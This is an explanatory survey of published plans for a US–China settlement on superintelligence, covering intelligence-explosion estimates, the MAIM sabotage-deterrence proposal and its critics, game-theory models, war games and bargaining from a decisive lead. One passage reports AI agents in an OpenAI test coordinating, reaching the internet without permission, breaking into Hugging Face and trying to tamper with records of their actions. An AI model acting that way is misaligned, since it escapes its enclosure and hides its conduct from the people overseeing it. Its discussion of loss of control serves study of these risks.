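# Published proposals for a United States–China settlement on superintelligence

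## What a settlement would have to settle

Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but many AI companies have said they intend to, and most of the companies closest to it are American or Chinese. Since 2024, researchers, company heads and forecasters have published plans for how the United States and China might end their contest over superintelligence without war, without one state dominating the other, and without humans losing control of what they build. A settlement here means any lasting arrangement between the two governments over who may build superintelligence, when, and who controls it.

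Definitions of superintelligence differ slightly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that publishes forecasts of AI development, compares AI with the best humans rather than humans in general. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition that covers all cognitive tasks rather than nearly all. An inspector could not measure whether an AI met any of these definitions, so an agreement has to regulate something measurable instead. The usual candidate is compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI. It comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres, and engineers count it in FLOP, or arithmetic operations.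 Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

### How a small lead could grow

The worry about who reaches superintelligence first starts from the prospect of AI doing AI research. In an intelligence recursion, AI systems do all of that research, and each generation builds the next. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, which on paper equals the labour of a million researchers who never stop. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

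An intelligence explosion is the very fast rise in AI capability that a recursion might cause. For it to happen, the workforce of AI researchers has to grow faster than the difficulty of the research, which increases because the easy discoveries are made first. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) expresses this balance as a single number, r, the returns to research effort once AI does all the work. If r is below 1, progress slows. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if r is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as r stays there. The paper cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill, based on historical data, that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

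Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, acknowledge that "no other bottleneck" is a strong assumption. Researchers need compute to run experiments. If that need grows in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot produce an explosion. A single training run can also take three months or more, however clever the researchers are. Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% earlier in the year. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it.

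A decisive lead is an advantage in AI large enough for its holder to overpower or dictate terms to every rival. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues guessed that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A developer working at ten times today's pace would make five years of today's progress in that time, so even a six-month lead might become decisive. On the estimate above, reaching the tenfold pace would take a year and a half, which would probably give the rival some warning.

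Turning better AI into power over a nuclear-armed state is a further and more speculative step. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of success. A state with a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's power and water systems could subdue its adversaries, though their nuclear weapons would still deter a nuclear attack. A state that could find every missile submarine and mobile launcher, or shoot down whatever survived a first strike, could remove that deterrent too. They call this second outcome a strategic monopoly. Chan and colleagues give reasons for doubt: physical experiments and supply chains take time, AI may become superhuman in a few narrow fields long before it does so generally, and the technology may spread to rivals before anyone can exploit it. Still, a government only has to think a decisive lead is possible to be frightened.

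### The dangers, and how they pull against each other

The danger that follows most directly is domination by one state, which may also mean domination by a few people within that state. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that if developers in the forecast scenario AI 2027 succeed in making their AI do what they want, power passes by default to a double-digit number of technology magnates and members of the US executive branch. A settlement that covered only the balance of power between Washington and Beijing would not address this danger.

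War is the second danger, because a state that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to attack while it still can. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so these cases show that serious people consider preventive attacks under such pressure, but not how often they carry them out.

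Loss of human control is another risk. Developers shape an AI's goals through training rather than writing them line by line, so the system can end up misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what they intended. In a recursion, people would no longer do the work that lets them notice misalignment, and a misaligned system could pass its faults on to its successors. Hendrycks and colleagues call loss of control "highly likely and the default" if anyone starts a recursion at full speed with today's safeguards. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. These judgements concern different events, and nobody has a way to test either.

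There is some evidence about the smaller failures that might come before a takeover. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the others. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with records of their actions. The incident was far short of a takeover, but it shows AI systems getting out of an enclosure built by a leading developer.

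The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that a state that builds superintelligence either keeps control of it, and can then undermine its rivals, or loses control of it and endangers everyone. Either outcome threatens a rival state, which therefore has a motive to interfere before the project finishes.

Measures against one danger can increase the others. Washington, fearing Chinese domination, might gather its chips and best researchers in one desert compound to build superintelligence first. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission has suggested a crash project of this sort, modeled on the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that satellites would easily spot the compound and that Beijing would have reason to attack it before the work was done. The officials in charge, believing that finishing second would mean subjection, might also accept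 a risk of 10% or more of losing control. When physicists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million.

### Three kinds of settlement

Proposals that all promise to end the contest may be aiming at quite different arrangements.

A stand-off requires no formal agreement: neither side proceeds toward superintelligence, because each expects the other to stop it by force or sabotage. An agreement on pace sets how fast the two sides proceed, if at all. A division of long-term control determines who directs superintelligence once it exists and who receives what it produces, possibly for as long as people exist.

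An arrangement can achieve one of these and leave the rest open. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a stand-off, which would postpone superintelligence without deciding who will eventually hold it, and they do not intend it to last for decades. The halt that Scher and colleagues have drafted is an agreement on pace. They suggest conditions for lifting it, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a globally monitored development project, but leave later leaders to work out how power would be divided afterwards. In one ending of AI 2027, the United States offers China resources in space once both have superintelligence, which divides future resources but does nothing about the race that came before. An early promise to share faces the commitment problem, in which a party that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise now not to use that strength.

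The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, covers both pace and long-term control, but gives long-term control less prominence. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team moved the division of the galaxies from the main text to an epilogue and a supplement because they feared putting off readers in Washington. That was probably sensible, but policymakers who read only the main text will miss this division, which is the most permanent part of the bargain.

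Diplomacy has not got as far as any of this. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to establish a channel for reporting AI incidents. As VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes it, the channel does not set up a stand-off, a pace or a division.

The table lists the main proposals by date. The earliest dated entry is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Scher and colleagues class it among plans to race ahead while slowing opponents. Several authors have proposed a joint project, which Hendrycks and colleagues liken to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. AI 2027, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a forecast rather than a recommendation, but the table includes it because it describes a deal.

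| Date | Proposal | Author | Kind of settlement | Moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Bargaining from a decisive lead | Amodei | Division of control on the leader's terms | After one side is clearly ahead |
| By March 2025 | Joint international project | Several | Agreement on pace, with shared control | Before any state builds superintelligence alone |
| March 2025 | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | Hendrycks and colleagues | Stand-off | Already, by default |
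| April 2025 | AI 2027, "slowdown" ending | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Division of control | Once both sides have superintelligence |
| November 2025 | Treaty forbidding superintelligence | Scher and colleagues | Agreement on a pace of zero | Before AI can automate AI research |
| July 2026 | AI 2040: Plan A | AI Futures Project | Agreement on pace, then division of control | Late 2020s; handover to AI around 2040 |

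The plans differ more sharply in the last column than in the one before it. If the two states wait to bargain until one or both have superintelligence, they could know far more about what there is to divide. But waiting depends on nobody having struck first or lost control before then.

### What to ask of each plan

A settlement would need verification, which means ways for each party to confirm that the others are keeping the agreement without having to take their word for it. In a stand-off, each state has to see enough of its rival's work to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service. Under a halt, each needs assurance that no other party is developing AI in secret. Chips make this easier to check, because frontier training takes thousands of them and they are expensive and hard to hide in bulk. Research ideas are much harder to monitor, and for those Scher and colleagues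 fall back on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. A division of long-term control may require the hardest check, confirming that a finished superintelligence will honour the terms, and no one yet knows how to do that.

A settlement would have to establish who must trust whom. The two governments trust each other very little. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that Chinese officials naturally view any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". Most of the plans accept this and are designed to work without goodwill. But they still tend to require trust in someone or something else, whether the inspectors and their instruments, the companies that run the data centres, or whichever party is ahead. Plan A requires trust in the AI systems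 themselves, which around 2040 receive the final say over nuclear weapons, provided that people have by then become very certain of their alignment.

The two countries would have to decide when the arrangement must be in place, but forecasts of when it will be needed keep changing. When AI 2027 came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion was 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten. That December the AI Futures Project published a new model that put the full automation of coding some three to five years later than its previous model had. In November 2026 the group titled an update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", according to the bibliography of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). One team's estimates have thus moved by years in each direction within twenty months, and whether a plan that needs several years of preparation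 would be ready in time depends on which estimate is right.

Checking compliance also gets harder over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If that continued, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 370 three years from now, and inspectors would have to find much smaller clusters. The agreement itself may also collapse over time. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, as Astral Codex Ten notes, and the START treaties between Washington and Moscow held for a few decades before the last of them expired in 2026. Alexander concludes that the two states should aim to get what they want from a deal within a decade or two of signing, before it falls apart.

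## Deterrence by threatening to sabotage a rival's project

To deter a state is to persuade it not to do something by threatening to make the attempt fail or to make the state lose more than it gains. Nuclear powers have relied on deterrence since the early Cold War. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed using it to keep any state from building superintelligence alone. In the stand-off they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, each state holds back because its rivals would sabotage any bid for AI dominance.

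Proponents argue for deterrence partly by ruling out the alternatives. Leaving AI companies unrestricted would let anyone who could pay obtain dangerous systems. A voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the same capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it, and because neither side could check that the other had stopped. A crash programme to build superintelligence first would invite an attack. Deterrence, by contrast, can begin as soon as states recognise the position they are already in.

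### The argument and the escalation ladder

The case for MAIM comes down to four premises:

1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could dominate every other state, or could lose control of it and endanger them all.
2. Rival states will understand this, and will notice such a project before it finishes.
3. They can disrupt the project, because it depends on large and fragile facilities.
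4. A government that expects disruption will therefore not make the attempt.

The logic applies to any pair of rivals, so either the United States or China could be the one racing to build superintelligence or the one threatening sabotage.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder. It starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and physical attacks on the same targets. The last step is broader hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. A rival could start low and escalate only if the project continued, which would give the other government chances to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

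A state might try to protect its project from sabotage by building its data centre underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building a standard data centre and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Rivals could interfere during the extra years of construction, or threaten something else the state values.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the stand-off would need upkeep to last. It proposes that governments tell one another how they would respond to particular actions, stop chip smuggling, and build large data centres far from cities. It also calls for enough inspection to let a rival distinguish a bid for dominance from work on a consumer chatbot, and for an understanding that no country will fortify its data centres. The model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which Washington and Moscow limited their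 missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

### Prevention instead of retaliation

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other would still be able to destroy it in return. The mechanisms are quite different, though, because punishment under MAD follows an attack, while sabotage under MAIM comes before the project can finish. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, who works at the Center for AI Safety, reply to the proposal's main critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

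One of those critics, Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research institute, thinks the difference makes the Cold War analogy fail. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that the Cold War never became a direct war because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM would make striking first a standing policy.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney examine seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective. They find four missing from MAIM: a clear red line (a stated act that would trigger the threatened response), visible warning of an attack, certainty about who launched it, and a shared understanding of the rules. They doubt the other three because a state might lose its ability to retaliate, its retaliation might not work, and AI, unlike a warhead, might escape its owner's control.

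Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or attribution. Sabotage sets a project back whether or not anyone can prove who did it, and a government that expects anonymous sabotage still has a reason not to start. This seems right about what deters the project, but attribution matters after the sabotage, when the victim decides whom to blame. Hendrycks and colleagues warn, in discussing AI-assisted cyberattacks on infrastructure, that difficulty in tracing an attacker raises the risk of escalation between great powers. The same worry surely applies to cyberattacks on data centres.

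### Would sole possession be decisive?

Wildeford and Delaney give three reasons to doubt that the first state to reach superintelligence would dominate the rest. AI may keep improving without a sudden jump, in which case China, which they judged to be about six months behind, would stay close. A rival might also steal the finished model. And nuclear states could protect their arsenals well enough to strike back even if they lagged in AI.

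Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, reaching some fields before others. Many of its advantages would probably take years to become tangible, because discoveries would still have to be tested and goods made. On this view, no single moment would offer anyone absolute power, so a preventive attack would never make sense.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion could turn a gap of a few months today into an enormous gap in capability once one side's research runs at machine speed. They add that most of the leading AI companies are planning for something like this, and that states cannot base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong. The evidence on how large the lead is and how fast automated research might go is discussed with the proposals to bargain from a lead.

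Theft is a weaker objection than it looks. An unsigned comment beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay defends the proposal by pointing out that stealing a rival's model narrows the gap, and so counts as one of the measures MAIM includes. A thief also needs enough chips to run the stolen model. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later solo review of the strongest reasons on each side, Oscar Delaney notes that China's shortage of compute might keep it behind even with identical models.

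Delaney also rewords the premise to depend on whether China *expects* American superintelligence to strip it of power. This helps the premise's defenders, because the premise can hold even if Beijing's expectation is wrong. But it also means the premise fails if Beijing doesn't expect to lose power, even if it actually would. Mazarr reports that neither government currently appears to foresee a sudden defeat, and that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Delaney gives this first step about a 70% chance of holding.

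The danger of losing control of a superintelligence gives a government a second reason to fear a rival's reckless project, even if it thinks no state could ever use superintelligence to dominate the world. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that even allies would have grounds for alarm. This reason does not depend on the size of anyone's lead, but it applies only if governments take the danger seriously.

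### Would rivals see it in time?

For deterrence to work, a rival government has to understand what superintelligence would mean and know how far the other side has got. On the first point, Hendrycks and Khoja reply to sceptics that intelligence services need little reason to spy on foreign AI, and that many American security analysts already know these arguments. Chinese analysts are presumably as alert. Even if so, the leaders who would have to order an attack may not be. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more inclined than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of AI can reach superintelligence.

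Judging a rival's progress looks harder. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the easiest things to count, such as chips, data centres and total compute, are unreliable signs of progress. New algorithms or more efficient use of data can matter as much, and they don't show up in satellite images. His example is DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, which took far less computing infrastructure than its American competitors and surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

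A mistake in either direction could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's cases, Washington sees China stockpiling chips and concludes that it is racing for superintelligence, but China is preparing a national cloud computing service. Washington sabotages a harmless project and China retaliates. In the other, American agencies miss a new model design and China reaches superintelligence first. Each government would know that the other faced the same uncertainty, so each might attack early for fear that the other was about to.

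Arnold raises further difficulties. Development is spread over many companies and sites, with at least a dozen laboratories in the United States. A state could plant false information to make its progress look slower than it was. Spying to monitor a rival is also hard to distinguish from spying to copy its work, so monitoring could speed up the race it is supposed to restrain. The AI-assisted inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues hope for might eventually help, but Arnold points out that the tools do not exist yet.

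Mazarr quotes an earlier essay in which he and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller made a similar complaint. They predicted that two governments would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity, in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. They argue that the race to superintelligence creates these problems with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least includes measures to reduce them. This is a fair account of where the fear comes from, but states would still lack information about each other's projects, and a doctrine that treats sabotage as legitimate could make officials quicker to act on a bad guess.

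### Where the red line would lie

The proposal's clearest red line is the start of an intelligence recursion. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of superintelligence, examines this choice in *Refining MAIM* (2025). He tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern red lines. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, and its rivals must be able to monitor the line and explain where it is.

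Abecassis mainly worries that a recursion is about the last possible point at which to draw the line. The same AI systems can write ordinary software one week and do AI research the next, so little separates acceptable use from a bid for dominance. If the recursion took only days or weeks to reach superintelligence, rivals might not detect it and respond in time.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the interval at months to years, which would leave plenty of time. In a calculation by Chan and colleagues, the pace of research takes about a year and a half to rise tenfold, which fits this answer better than it fits Abecassis's fear. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if waiting for a recursion proved too late, inspections could support an earlier line.

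Drawing the line earlier is also difficult, because a foreign government would have to judge from a distance how capable a rival's AI might become. As Abecassis explains, AI systems tend to improve across many tasks at once, so a company trying only to build a better programming assistant could also end up with a better AI researcher. Developers cannot predict very well how capable their next model will be. They can also keep improving a model after training, so one that passed inspection might later become dangerous.

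A state can also use salami slicing, which means taking many small steps, none of them large enough to justify a response. AI's share of Anthropic's research grew from about 1% to 26% within 2026, and it is hard to say at what point in that growth China should have become alarmed.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not think a red line has to be precise. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Courts enforce laws that require "reasonable" conduct without a list of what is reasonable. Continued talks could clarify where each side stood, and if they failed, the other side would learn from a first, mild act of sabotage that it had gone too far. Delaney gives a similar example. Nobody has published exactly what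 a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO member shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would happen.

The examples show that vague threats can deter, but they all involve events that everyone would notice. A power cut or a fighter jet in the wrong airspace is public within minutes, whereas a recursion would begin inside a company's data centre, possibly as an increase in something the company was already doing. A vague line is tolerable when both sides can see the act, but here they would be guessing where the line was and whether a recursion had begun.

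Inspection would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand it. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish violations that it could not detect without inspection. He thinks the threat could win access only if states threatened something other than dangerous AI projects, which would look much more like blackmail.

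### What sabotage could achieve

Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is strongest when it rests on the present state of the industry. Frontier AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, housed in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Few suppliers can make the best chips. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja described security at most laboratories as remarkably lax. Fixing all these weaknesses would take time and effort that a state in a race would rather spend on developing AI.

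The critics mostly question how far sabotage would set a project back. Wildeford and Delaney point out that an owner can rebuild a data centre, move the work elsewhere or spread it over several sites. Abecassis adds that developers watch training closely and can return to an earlier saved version when something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it might have reached. Mazarr and his colleagues argue that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

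Sabotage would probably delay a determined project and might not end it. But it could do harm beyond the physical damage, because a government that suspects tampering may hesitate to trust its own AI with military work. As Delaney notes, an untrustworthy AI is a poor basis for a decisive lead.

These vulnerabilities may not last. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the stand-off the default, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence over racing, warns that AI could improve surveillance and cyber defence enough to make covert sabotage infeasible. States would then have no threat milder than a missile strike, and the balance would become dangerously unstable.

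*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more hopeful, because governments can deliberately increase their ability to see and interrupt a rival's work. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI companies, so that rivals can still monitor their work. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, and it would be difficult to design security that let Chinese intelligence in and kept everyone else out.

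### Would the threat restrain anyone?

Even if China could detect and damage an American project, it would also have to be willing to do so, and Washington would have to believe that it was. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that risking American domination was better than risking nuclear war. The United States could encourage that conclusion, and so deter the sabotage, by promising massive retaliation.

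Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also object that threatening to sabotage another country's AI is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total power over everyone else is doing the coercing, and its rivals are defending themselves. They admit that few governments currently regard building superintelligence as a grave provocation, but they expect attitudes to change once officials understand the stakes. They say nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They may be right, but attitudes would have to change before the project finished, and Washington would have to share Beijing's view of who was the aggressor.

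RAND's more basic objection is that a state loses its project if it gives it up, and loses much the same thing if it carries on and its rivals sabotage the project. It might therefore as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a superintelligence project is worth 100 to a government if it succeeds and costs 10 whether or not it does. Let *p* be the chance that sabotage stops it. Trying is then worth 100 × (1 − *p*) − 10 on average, and holding back is worth zero, so the government should try if *p* is below 90%. If the government also loses 50 when rivals stop the project, the average value of trying falls to 100 × (1 − *p*) − 10 − 50 × *p*, and it should try only if *p* is below 60%.

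In general, the threshold is (value of success − cost of trying) ÷ (value of success + penalty). The table shows how it changes with the stakes. In the third case, the government also expects that a rival will build superintelligence if it does not, and that it will lose 50 as a result. This raises the difference between success and failure from 100 to 150.

| Case | Stake | Cost of trying | Added penalty | Chance of sabotage needed to deter |
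|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses only the project | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90% |
| Loses the project and pays a penalty | 100 | 10 | 50 | 60% |
| Also fears that a rival will succeed | 150 | 10 | 50 | 70% |
| Expects an enormous prize | 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 94% |

Abecassis objects that the prize is so large that it nearly cancels the effect of MAIM's penalty. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes MAIM, describes the stakes as permanent supremacy or ruin, and a government that believed this would accept a very high chance of failure. To deter it, rivals would need a much heavier penalty. They would have to move from denial (making the act fail) to punishment (making the state regret it). Punishment could mean attacks on targets outside the AI industry, and Abecassis expects it to carry a much higher risk of escalation.

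The arithmetic assumes that governments care only about average outcomes. A cautious leadership might give up at much lower odds of sabotage, since it would risk losing a vast investment and possibly going to war, while a frightened one might continue whatever the odds. The table also suggests that reassurance can partly substitute for threats, since removing the fear that a rival will finish first lowers the threshold from 70% to 60%.

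Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research. It might choose safer methods if its rivals reserved their harshest threats for a recursion. Ignoring repeated warnings would also reveal its intentions, and others "could then justifiably consider sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a state which foresaw all this would race regardless of the consequences.

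This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow and manage a race, but it is considerably weaker than the original claim that the race would not happen. The racing state would also have a strong incentive to hurry because, as Mazarr points out, a government that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck might be able to stop them.

Delaney, who is sympathetic to the argument, estimates a 70% chance that China comes to expect the loss of its power, a 60% chance that it then sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States then backs down. Multiplying these gives about 25%, so MAIM is less likely than not on his estimates. They are one researcher's judgements, and the three steps influence one another, since China is less likely to act if it expects Washington to escalate.

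### Models and war games

Two RAND studies use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two identical countries. They define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that can substitute for human thought in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country decides once, without knowing the other's decision, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by spending less effort on reducing risks, which makes the resulting AGI riskier. Exactly one country develops AGI first, and its benefit depends on how much being first is worth. The other country benefits from adopting the technology later.

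When the advantage of coming first outweighs the perceived risks of haste, both countries are likely to accelerate. They can get stuck racing because each would be worse off slowing down alone, even though both would gain from slowing down together. When the perceived risks outweigh the advantage, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The players in this game cannot sabotage each other, so it models the problem MAIM is meant to solve but does not test MAIM. In this model, a believable threat of sabotage would favour cooperation by reducing the expected benefit of racing, but the model does not address whether the threat would be believable.

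*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes sabotage in its model of competition between the United States and China. In a single round, both countries would enjoy the most economic growth if they cooperated, but the dominant equilibrium, the outcome to which their separate incentives lead them, is that each sabotages the other. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of striking first, each of which makes the competition fiercer and the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible, though not certain, only when he includes accumulating dangers to both countries, such as misuse or AI that pursues the wrong goals.

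Root's result supports the assumption by Hendrycks and colleagues that states have an incentive to interfere with each other's AI. But it also poses a problem for their proposal, because in a working stand-off the threat of sabotage would mostly be enough, whereas in Root's basic game the two sides actually sabotage each other.

Abecassis describes two tabletop war games, one based on the scenario AI 2027, in which people played the governments and companies. The American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, which slowed them both. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he warns that the sample is small.

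Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes another exercise, Intelligence Rising, in which teams usually play four of the main actors in the AI race. Governments that believed they were falling behind sometimes took military action to keep the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The game's developers said they had grown more concerned about this over time. This is weak evidence of how readily real leaders would attack, because the players risk nothing by ordering an attack. It does suggest that the motive central to MAIM occurs to people playing a side that is behind.

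If constant sabotage only slowed the race, the result would fall short of the stalemate that the 2025 proposal described. Six extra months could still be useful if developers spent them learning to control their systems rather than repairing damage and keeping their work secret.

### A settlement, or a way to reach one

The proposal changed slightly during 2025, but its central argument stayed the same. In March, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang stressed that the stand-off could provide stability without lengthy treaty negotiations, while recommending inspections to make it safer. By September, Hendrycks and Khoja, writing without Schmidt and Wang, were distinguishing minimal forms of MAIM, which need no treaty, from more stable forms that include verification and enforcement. They also played down the comparison with nuclear deterrence, calling it a teaching device, and said that MAIM could be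 useful without preventing superintelligence altogether.

Both texts treat the stand-off as temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. They argue that deterrence can lead there because governments will not hurry to open their data centres to foreign inspectors without a strong reason. The risk of sabotage supplies one, since a state that can prove its projects are harmless gives its rivals less cause to attack them. Once inspections exist, the two sides can agree on more precise limits, and the threat of sabotage remains in the background to enforce them. Hendrycks and Khoja say that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a halt without such a threat.

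Nuclear history gives this some support, since the United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to limit their weapons and observe each other's forces. But the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty came 23 years after the first Soviet atomic test, and few forecasts put superintelligence that far away.

A threatened state could instead hide and protect its projects. Several of the critics recommend something close to this. Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, starts with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI. The United States would then conceal, disperse and harden parts of its AI industry, keep up in research, and prepare the rest of society for accidents and misuse. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes making the industry more resilient and developing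 ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. It does not try to restrict the pace of AI progress.

These plans and MAIM would undermine each other. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to renounce concealed and dispersed data centres, which would also make a later agreement harder to verify. Resilience also offers little protection if a rival loses control of its own superintelligence, unless the defences could withstand that too. But a state that can survive an attack has less reason to panic and launch one. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that hardening is slow and expensive while training remains concentrated in a few huge sites. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, hiding will get cheaper, and the period in which deterrence could push states toward inspection may be fairly short.

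Delaney similarly argues that even if a stand-off formed, its survival would depend on verification, because a government that could not confirm its rival's restraint would be tempted to break out first. With good verification, the two countries could raise their capabilities slowly together, under a continuing threat of sabotage. That would be an agreement on pace, but the stand-off alone would not settle what the pace should be or who would control superintelligence at the end.

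Deterrence by sabotage would also involve states other than the United States and China. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state must expect sabotage if *any* rival finds its project unacceptable, and Russia has weaker AI companies but a large nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in that position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leaders' work. Even if the United States and China reached an understanding that satisfied them both, Russia might still find one of their projects unacceptable.

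Abecassis would keep the threats but apply them much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the gathering of large numbers of them in data centres. Rivals can monitor factories and data centres far more easily than they can judge an AI's abilities. However, deterrence would then prevent advanced AI in general, including its benefits, and the two governments would need to agree on how many chips were too many. This proposal is close to the draft treaty forbidding superintelligence, which also lets its members act against violators.

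## Negotiating from a decisive lead

A government that doubts it can stop its rival might try to get far ahead instead. Under this plan, the United States and its allies build a lead in AI that China can no longer close, then offer China a bargain. The leader's AI capabilities provide most of the pressure on China to accept and most of the inducements, such as new medicines, faster growth and protection from attack.

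### The plan in 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out one version in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to match human researchers by about 2027 and superintelligence to follow within a few years. He thought superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, so "the free world's very survival will be at stake". *Against racing to AGI* quotes that line to sum up the view it opposes. Aschenbrenner wanted American companies to guard their models and research against Chinese spies, and he expected the US government to take over the final stages of the work.

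Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win the race to superintelligence. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's internal affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of the technology. China would accept safety rules and limits on the technology's spread. Aschenbrenner reasoned that Chinese leaders who knew they had lost would have no better choice, and that a deal at that point would spare both countries a desperate last-minute attack.

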